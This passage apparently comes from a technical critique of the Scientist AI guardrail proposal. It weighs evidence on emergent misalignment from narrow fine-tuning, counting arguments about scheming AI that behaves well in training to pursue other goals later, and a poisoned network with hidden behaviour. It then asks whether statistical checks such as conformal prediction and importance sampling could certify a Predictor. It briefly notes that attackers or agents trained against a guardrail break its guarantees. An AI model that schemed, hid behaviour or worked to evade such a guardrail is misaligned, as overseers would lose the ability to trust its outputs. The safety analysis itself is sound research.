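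The rarity argument does not show that harm from uncoordinated honest mistakes is rare. If one false negative is enough to cause the harm, Theorem 5.26 still holds, but R_shell is about as large as the probability of that error. If 1 per cent of Predictors make the error, the bound is at least 1 per cent, because C_bad is at least 1.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Research on language models shows that a broad change in behaviour can have a simple internal cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to write insecure code by training it further on a small set of examples. The model also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This broad effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026)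 recounts.

Other narrow training data have similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, along a direction associated with honesty in the original model. Two versions of this adjustment raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent and lowered the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

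*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers more direct evidence of a shared cause. It reports that four unrelated types of harmful training data acted through the same small set of activation directions, which were present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. The first gradient step was already linked to the broad misalignment, which suggests that a feature visible to training can carry information about a coordinated pattern of bad behaviour, in which case K_B(t) would be large.

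A small change to the weights can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning is restricted to a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest adjustments developers can make to a layer of weights.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a question about loss bands. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for networks that fitted the training data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that combined better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. In this setting, broadly misaligned networks were common among trained networks with low loss. Because the experiment covered only trained networks, its results can't distinguish a large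 R_shell from a large C_bad.

These models learned to imitate harmful examples, whereas the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would lose accuracy by copying them. Their Scientist AI design also records a text as something a particular source wrote, which is meant to stop the network from adopting the source's character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score identical outputs, and that this rate does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

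These experiments count against treating thousands of related errors as independent, though they do not show that a Predictor would become malicious. For example, a Predictor might have an internal feature that marks descriptions as routine and lowers the estimated harm of everything it marks. If that feature responded to an official tone, one fault would produce false negatives across many subjects.

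### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

C_bad would be 1 if training selected networks at random from those with a given loss. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Several studies have compared the networks SGD finds with those that random sampling would find.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) estimated how often SGD and uniform sampling of weights with zero training error would each arrive at particular functions that fit the training data. The frequencies were similar enough for the paper to call the results promising evidence that SGD behaves like uniform sampling, though it also discusses signs that the two sometimes differ.

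Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with random sampling on several standard networks and datasets. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the data perfectly varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of these functions, mostly simple ones, accounted for most of the probability, and SGD mostly found the same functions. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to first order, with second-order differences.

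This is good evidence that training does not usually distort the distribution much. But C_bad depends on the worst distortion of a rare set, not on typical behaviour. Suppose dangerous networks have a probability of 10^−12 under random sampling and 10^−6 under SGD. C_bad is then at least a million, yet a researcher who trained 100,000 networks would probably see no dangerous ones.

Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior over weights. SGD with added random noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions of the loss than along shallow ones, which distorts the probabilities within each low-loss region. They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, that training ends up in each region with probability proportional to the region's probability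 at initialisation. This would keep C_bad near 1 if each region were entirely dangerous or entirely safe, but it would not limit C_bad if dangerous networks were scattered within mostly safe regions.

They also tested a "poisoned" image classifier, trained to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The region of similarly behaving networks around it was smaller than the region around an ordinary classifier. This fits the idea that networks with a hidden defect are rarer at the same training loss, and it favours a small R_shell. The method distinguished the two networks even on training images where they behaved alike, so it might eventually help developers detect hidden behaviour. However, the poisoned network's region was the larger one for much of training and became smaller only late in the run.

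Training the poisoned network also required an explicit reward for bad performance. Bengio and colleagues could fairly point out that their training would include no such reward.

### The dispute over counting

The rarity argument is a counting argument, and researchers have used such arguments to reach opposite conclusions. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, considers one in a report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. In this argument, many different goals could motivate a schemer, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so there are "more" schemers that do well in training. Other things being equal, one should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that there are far more harmless ways to be wrong than dangerous ones.

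Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject Carlsmith's argument with a parody in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^(430 million) ways to assign a sum to every pair. Almost all of the functions that fit a training set of 992 problems fail on new problems. By the same counting argument, networks should never learn to add, but they do. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

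Critics replied in the comments that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the weights. Many settings can implement the same function, and more of them implement a simple function than a complex one. If a rule takes up 100 of a network's 1,000 bits, the other 900 can have any value, so 2^900 settings implement the rule. Only 2^100 settings implement a lookup table that takes up 900 bits. Counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise, and it makes counting arguments equivalent to arguments from simplicity. Another commenter asked what counting contributes once simplicity determines the weights.

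This dispute does not affect the definition of R_shell, which uses the probability of drawing a network's weights. The geometric argument that R_shell is small is more open to objection, because it gives each query its own direction, which amounts to counting functions. By the same reasoning, a Predictor with a low training loss would almost certainly give arbitrary answers to queries outside its training. Real networks avoid this because they use the same weights for many queries, but sharing weights also means that an error on one query often comes with errors on others. The correction K_B^μ has to account for the whole difference between the geometric argument and real networks, and Bengio and colleagues do not estimate it for any real network.

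The 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a more general objection using Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. This probability is undefined until one specifies how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

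One commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possible minds. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and argued that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. In terms of Theorem 5.26, a small R_shell provides little reassurance unless one also knows how training selects.

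### Refuting and certifying the bound

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that R_shell and C_bad cannot be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many networks, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one narrow loss band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. If 1,000 independent runs produce no dangerous Predictor, developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of a run producing one is below about 0.3 per cent. To get that bound below one in a million, the floor in the shared-cause example, they would need about three million runs without a dangerous Predictor.

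Even these figures assume that researchers can recognise a dangerous Predictor. The definition of deployment risk uses the exact posterior, so a strict test is possible only in small simulated worlds like the exploding bandit. In those worlds, researchers could also compare networks with the same loss, as the paper proposes, to see whether gradients, curvature or other visible features predict which ones have a dangerous pattern of errors. Accurate predictions would indicate a large K_B(t). It would be encouraging if these features predicted little, but a network trained on language might still contain shared causes that a small simulated world lacks.

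## How statisticians and scientists check estimators that are exact only in the limit

Bengio and colleagues defend their limit results by noting that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory. Such guarantees are also routine in applied statistics. Pollsters, factory inspectors and astronomers all use methods that are exact only for an infinite sample or an infinitely long computation, but they rarely rely on the limit theorem alone. They also calculate the error at their actual sample size, or run checks that can show when a particular answer is wrong.

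### A confidence interval that can get worse with more data

Suppose an inspector tests n items and finds that a share p̂ of them is defective. The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share p is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The interval's coverage is the probability that it contains p. For any fixed p between 0 and 1, the coverage approaches 0.95 as n grows. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated the coverage at finite sample sizes and found that it repeatedly rises and falls as n grows. When p is 0.5, the coverage is 0.951 for 17 observations, 0.904 for 18 and 0.919 for 40.

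Anyone can check the first two figures by counting sequences of coin tosses. With 17 tosses of a fair coin, the interval contains 0.5 if there are 5 to 12 heads. It misses 0.5 for 6,428 of the 131,072 possible sequences, or 4.9 per cent. With 18 tosses, five heads give an interval from 0.07 to 0.485, which misses 0.5. The interval therefore contains 0.5 only for 6 to 12 heads, and misses it for 9.6 per cent of sequences.

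The jumps are larger when p is small. The table covers p = 0.005, or one defective item in 200.

| Items tested | Upper end of the interval if one item is defective | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 591 | 0.005006 | 0.945 |
| 592 | 0.004997 | 0.792 |

When a sample contains exactly one defect, testing 592 items instead of 591 moves the interval's upper end from just above the true value to just below it. Such samples occur about 15 per cent of the time, so the coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. If the sample contains no defects, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0. A developer who saw no failures in 592 tests of an AI system and used this formula would conclude that the system never fails.

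The coverage converges pointwise in p but not uniformly, because for any fixed sample size it falls to zero as p approaches 0. Textbooks try to exclude the bad cases by requiring, for example, that np(1 − p) be at least 5 or 10, but users can't check this because they don't know p. Brown and colleagues prove that even when the rule holds, the lowest coverage over the allowed values of p stays at or below 0.875 for a minimum of 5 and 0.926 for a minimum of 10 as n grows without bound.

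For samples of more than 40, Brown and colleagues recommend a better method by Agresti and Coull, which adds two defective and two sound items to the data before applying a formula of the same form. With one defect among 592 items, the upper end of the interval rises to 0.011, and with none it is 0.008. Statisticians could find the fault and test the remedy because the problem has only one unknown number, and they can calculate the exact coverage for any value of it.

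### Sampling chains that agree and are all wrong

Markov chain Monte Carlo also has a limit theorem. In the valve example, the product of prior and likelihood was 0.009 for a sound valve and 0.036 for a defective one. A simple sampler moves between the two theories. From "sound" it always moves to "defective", because the product there is higher. From "defective" it moves back with probability 0.009/0.036, or 0.25, and otherwise stays. In the long run it spends four times as many steps at "defective" as at "sound", which matches the posterior probability of 0.8. The sampler uses only the ratio of the two products, so it avoids the infeasible sum over all theories.

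The theorem guarantees that if the sampler can reach every region with positive posterior probability, its long-run averages converge to the posterior's averages. It does not specify how long this takes. Suppose two clusters of theories each have half the posterior probability, and the sampler crosses between them about once in a million steps. A run of 10,000 steps has only about a 1 per cent chance of visiting both clusters, yet its averages will look stable.

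Practitioners therefore run several chains from scattered starting points and compare them. The usual measure is R-hat, which Gelman and Rubin introduced in 1992. If W is the average variance within the chains and B is the variance of their means, then for long chains

R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W).

If four chains each have a variance of 1 and their means are 0, 0, 3 and 3, then B is 3 and R-hat is 2. A common rule is to reject a run unless R-hat is below 1.01. The comparison can still fail by chance. If each chain is equally likely to start in either cluster, all four start in the same one an eighth of the time, and R-hat will then be close to 1.

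*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) shows that the traditional R-hat can also miss a failure to converge when the chains have heavy tails or different variances. For example, if one chain has the same mean as the others but is ten times as spread out, the between-chain variance B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. The paper's version replaces each value with its rank among all the draws, and also compares how far the draws lie from the median, which reveals the difference in spread.

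Another standard check is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise estimate. Each step of a chain usually stays close to the previous one, so 10,000 draws with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours may give an estimate only as precise as one from about 50 independent draws. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. A chain may estimate the average of a quantity well but its extremes badly, so Vehtari and colleagues added measures for individual quantiles.

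The statistician Radford Neal devised a test problem, known as Neal's funnel, in which a sampler's error concentrates in one region. A quantity v has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Nine other quantities are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation e^(v/2), which is about 20 at v = 6 and about 0.05 at v = −6. A step length that suits the wide mouth of the funnel is hundreds of times too long for the narrow neck, so a sampler tuned to the mouth rarely enters the neck.

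Suppose four chains all stay above v = −6. They miss only 2.3 per cent of the posterior probability, and their estimate of the mean of v is about 0.17 instead of 0, a small error for a quantity with a standard deviation of 3. But their estimate of the probability that v is below −6 is zero. R-hat doesn't reveal this error because all four chains miss the same region.

Some samplers give a separate warning. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which many statistical programs use, chooses its moves by simulating a particle rolling across a landscape shaped by the posterior. The particle's total energy should stay constant, but in the neck the landscape curves too sharply for the simulation's time steps, and the calculated energy can change by a large amount. The software reports this as a divergence. A cluster of divergences near the neck shows the user where the sampler is failing, and the user can then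 shorten the steps or rewrite the model in a form without a funnel. Divergences do not reveal a second cluster of theories that the particle never approaches, because the simulation is accurate everywhere the particle goes.

Even with these tools, users cannot be certain that a chain has converged, as Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues note in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (2021). The checks look for particular signs of failure, and a run that shows none of them may still be wrong.

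### Testing a posterior network on simulated data

The existing networks most similar to the Predictor are those that scientists train to infer the parameters of a simulator. An epidemiologist, for example, may be able to simulate an outbreak from given infection and recovery rates but not calculate the likelihood of an observed outbreak. Neural posterior estimation trains such a network in much the same way as Müller and colleagues do, except that the network outputs a distribution over the simulator's parameters instead of a prediction for a hidden outcome. Its limit is also the exact posterior.

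In 2018, Talts and colleagues described simulation-based calibration, which uses the simulator to test the network's approximate posterior. The tester draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, and has the network produce, say, 99 posterior draws for that dataset. If the approximation is exact, the true parameter value is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the values are sorted. The tester repeats this for many datasets and checks that every place occurs about equally often. If the true value comes first or last too often, the network's posteriors are too narrow.

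A posterior that is too narrow can be seriously misleading. If the exact posterior is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the network's is a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the network's 95 per cent intervals will contain the true value only 67 per cent of the time.

Hermans and colleagues used a related test to measure how common such overconfidence is. They compared the stated probability of the networks' intervals and regions with how often these contained the true parameters. The seven benchmarks included models of an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, and the collision of two black holes, with 1,024 to 131,072 training simulations. Every method they tested, including older ones that do not use neural networks, was overconfident in at least one setting. More simulations generally reduced the overconfidence but were not guaranteed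 to eliminate it.

Averaging the outputs of five networks widened the regions and consistently raised coverage above that of the average single network, though not always enough. Developers can also correct the stated levels after training. In the example above, an interval labelled 99.99 per cent contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time, so the developer can relabel it as 95 per cent. Relabelling corrects the average coverage, but it cannot move an interval that is in the wrong place.

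Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should worry more about overconfidence than about distance from the posterior. An approximation that is too narrow can be as far from the posterior as one that is too wide, but only the narrow one leads scientists to rule out values that may be correct. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which has a chapter based on this work, calls perfect posteriors an unfeasible goal and avoiding overconfidence a more realistic one. A Predictor's designers could also aim to avoid overconfidence, but they would need to define caution in terms of the guardrail's decisions, because answers near 0.5 can lead the guardrail to approve everything.

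Amortised methods are faster to test than methods that start afresh for each dataset, which require the tester to repeat the whole procedure many times. Testing 300 posteriors per problem from the non-amortised methods took months, while testing an amortised network on 100,000 simulated datasets took between a few hours and a few days. The amortised methods also tended to be less overconfident. A Predictor would also be fast to test, because testers could run millions of queries on it quickly.

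### Checks for one particular dataset

These tests measure averages over simulated datasets. A network could return the prior for every dataset and still pass, just as a network that gives every valve a 15 per cent chance of failing is calibrated if 15 per cent of valves fail. A network could also pass because its errors on some datasets offset its errors on others. If its 95 per cent intervals always miss the true value for one dataset in a hundred, and contain it 96 per cent of the time for the others, its overall coverage is still about 95 per cent.

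Hermans and colleagues point to a local coverage test as a way to assess a single posterior. The tester simulates many datasets, records whether the network's interval contains the true value for each, and trains a second model to predict this from the data. Given a real dataset, the second model estimates the coverage for similar data. A reliable estimate requires enough simulated datasets that resemble the real one. With only 100 of them, a measured coverage of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and with ten it is about 7.

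In 2025, Säilynoja and colleagues proposed posterior simulation-based calibration, which also focuses on the observed data. It draws parameters from the approximate posterior for the real dataset instead of from the prior, simulates additional data from them, and computes a new posterior from the real and simulated data together. The ranks should again be uniform. This tests the method under conditions similar to those of its actual use. However, if the approximate posterior leaves out a plausible theory, the test will rarely simulate data from that theory, so it may not reveal the omission.

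### Correcting a network with the likelihood

Gravitational-wave astronomers have a stronger check, because they can calculate how probable their data are under any set of parameters. When detectors record a signal from two merging black holes, astronomers want a posterior over properties such as the black holes' masses and distance. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used a trained network to propose parameter values, then corrected the result with importance sampling.

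Each proposed value θ receives a weight,

w(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) / q(θ),

where q is the probability density that the network gave it. Values that the network proposes too often receive low weights, and those that it proposes too rarely receive high ones. The effective number of draws is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

and dividing it by the actual number gives the sample efficiency. If the network matches the posterior exactly, all the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100 per cent.

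Suppose that, after two failed tests, a network assigns the sound and defective theories a probability of 0.5 each, but their posterior probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The weights are 0.009/0.5 = 0.018 and 0.036/0.5 = 0.072. In 1,000 draws with 500 of each theory, the weights total 45, of which 36 comes from the defective theory. Its corrected probability is therefore 36/45, or 0.8. The effective number of draws is about 735, so the efficiency is about 74 per cent. The check measures the network's error and removes it without calculating the posterior directly.

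Dax and colleagues analysed 42 black hole mergers with two models of the signal and tested their network on bad data. The last column of the table applies each efficiency to 100,000 draws, the number they used for each merger.

| Data | Sample efficiency | Effective draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mergers, faster signal model (median) | 10.9% | 10,900 |
| Mergers, slower signal model (median) | 4.4% | 4,400 |
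| Signals altered to mislead the network | about 0.01% | about 10 |
| A noise glitch without a signal | about 0.001% | about 1 |

For most mergers, the correction changed the network's answer only slightly. It made a larger difference for a signal called GW151012. There, the largest discrepancy in any single parameter between the network and a long Markov chain run fell from 0.053 nats to 0.0022, close to the 0.002 at which astronomers consider two results indistinguishable. With the slower signal model, the correction took about ten hours per merger, while standard methods would have needed several months. *BilbyFlow* (2026) packages neural posterior estimation as user-friendly software for gravitational-wave astronomers.

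A low efficiency is a reason for astronomers to look more closely, but it does not identify the cause of the problem. The signal GW200129 had an efficiency of at most 0.4 per cent. Its data contained a glitch, and possibly neither signal model describes the merger well. If a model does not fit the data, even a perfect correction would only produce the posterior under that model.

Efficiency can also be high when the network has missed a plausible theory. Suppose the network gives the theory that the valve is defective a probability of one in a million. A thousand draws will almost certainly all be "sound", with equal weights. The efficiency is then 100 per cent, but the corrected probability that the valve is defective is 0 instead of 0.8. Bengio worried in 2024 about networks that miss a plausible theory altogether, and importance sampling can't correct this error without drawing the missing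 theory at least once.

Dax and colleagues use a training loss that strongly discourages the network from missing possibilities, because the loss becomes infinite if the network assigns zero probability to something that is possible under the posterior. But the loss is finite if the network assigns a probability of one in a million, and it barely affects the average if such cases are rare in training.

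They also compared their results with a separate sampler's. Importance sampling should slightly underestimate the total probability of the data if it misses part of the posterior, and their estimates were a little below the sampler's. They then used a million draws from that sampler to start a new correction of GW151012, and the result closely matched the network's. They regard this as an indication, but not proof, that nothing important was missing.

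### Conformal prediction and its limit

Conformal prediction gives an exact guarantee for a finite sample, without requiring a prior or a correct model. For example, a network forecasts the pressure in a chemical plant, and its developers measure its error on 99 past cases not used in training. If the 95th smallest error is 3 bar, they report each new forecast as a range of plus or minus 3 bar. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of ranking among the lowest 95, in which case the true pressure lies within the range.

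The argument works for any network, however bad, because a poor network gets wide ranges. But the 95 per cent is an average over cases. Even a 99 per cent guarantee allows the method to fail on every case of a type that makes up 1 per cent of the total. Similarly, if 0.5 per cent of actions cause serious harm, always answering "no" to the question of whether an action is harmful is right 99.5 per cent of the time but misses every harmful action.

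A guarantee for each individual input would solve this, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why one is impossible without further assumptions. If a plant's temperature can take any value on a continuous scale, the developers will probably never have seen the exact temperature of the next case. They therefore cannot rule out from their data that the plant behaves completely differently at that temperature. A method that has to work for every possible plant must allow for this, which makes the range it gives too wide to be useful.

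Developers can partly solve this problem by calibrating separately for each group of cases, but they have to identify the groups in advance. To guarantee 99.9 per cent coverage for accidents involving one type of chemical, they also need at least 999 past cases of that type. With fewer, even a bound set at the largest past error does not guarantee enough coverage.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) proposes a different compromise, which penalises concentrated failures more than scattered ones. If m(x) is the probability of a miss at input x, the L^k norm of the miss rate is the k-th root of the average of m(x)^k. For k = 1 this is the ordinary average, so a limit of 0.05 allows a miss every time on 5 per cent of inputs. That share falls to 0.25 per cent for k = 2 and about 0.0006 per cent for k = 4. As k increases, the norm approaches the largest miss rate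 at any input, and controlling it becomes as hard as achieving the unattainable guarantee for each individual input.

Conformal prediction also assumes that nobody chooses the new cases by looking for misses. If an attacker submits many versions of a request, or an agent is trained against the guardrail, the new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the past ones, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

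### Which checks would work for a Predictor

The methods in this section rely on something outside the estimator to expose its errors. The table shows what developers would need to apply each check to a Predictor that answers open-ended questions in ordinary language.

| Check | Requirement | Available for a general Predictor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact calculation of coverage | A formula for the probability of every possible dataset | No |
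| Comparison of several runs | Compute to train several Predictors | Yes, but it misses errors that they share |
| Simulation-based calibration | Simulated worlds that resemble the real one | Only for some subjects |
| Importance sampling | Prior and likelihood calculated without the network | Mainly for small formal problems |
| Conformal prediction | Past queries with known outcomes, similar to future ones | For common questions with clear answers |

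The biggest difference from gravitational-wave astronomy is the missing likelihood. Physicists can take 15 numbers, calculate the signal they imply and compare it with the recording. In the Scientist AI design, a theory is a causal model of a vast number of statements. Calculating how probable a theory makes a collection of documents would usually require summing over all the facts the documents leave out, a kind of sum the network was meant to avoid. The Explainer can propose some of those facts, but the Predictor itself assigns their probabilities, so weights calculated from them would check the system against its own estimates.

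The proponents suggest tests that do not need a likelihood. Developers could check whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations of a question, and whether its answers are consistent when one statement contradicts or entails another. They could also compare pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert a fact or report someone's claim. These tests work on any query, including those about serious harm. Suppose the Predictor puts the probability of an explosion at 0.001, the probability that a valve is defective at 0.1, and the probability of an explosion given a defective valve at 0.2. The last two imply a probability of explosion of at least 0.02, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

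But consistent answers can still be wrong. If the Predictor has missed a theory about some hazard, it may give the same low estimate in every language, just as sampling chains can agree with one another when none of them has entered the neck of the funnel.

Developers could test the Predictor on simulated worlds, where the correct answers are known. They could draw a causal model from the prior, generate data from it and ask the Predictor questions about the result. But a random draw from a prior that favours short programs will look little like a hospital or a chemical plant. Simulators that engineers have built for particular systems would allow more realistic tests on the subjects they cover. Success on those subjects would be only indirect evidence about others.

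Real outcomes are the other source of answers, but the Scientist AI design restricts their use. To prevent training from favouring Predictors for their effects on the world, Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between saved versions of the network by their error after deployment. Developers may add the observed outcomes to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it, and they may choose between versions using data they already had. However, the rule makes it harder to correct errors that earlier tests missed and that appear only in deployment. Developers could still withdraw a faulty Predictor, but repeated withdrawal and retraining would itself start to select for Predictors that lead to particular outcomes.

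Scientists can also correct many of their mistakes later, which may not be possible if a guardrail approves the synthesis of a dangerous virus. An astronomer who sees a low sample efficiency can set the signal aside, improve the noise model and try again, and a wrong mass in a catalogue can be corrected the following year. An inspector whose 95 per cent intervals cover the truth only 92 per cent of the time will make somewhat more bad decisions, but later inspections may catch some of them.

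These obstacles are smaller for a guardrail with a narrow task. Engineers who run a chemical reactor may have a good simulator, a list of permitted actions and records of ordinary operation. They could test a Predictor on millions of simulated faults, oversampling the rare ones, and send any action outside the tested range to a human. They would still depend on the simulator to include the faults that matter.
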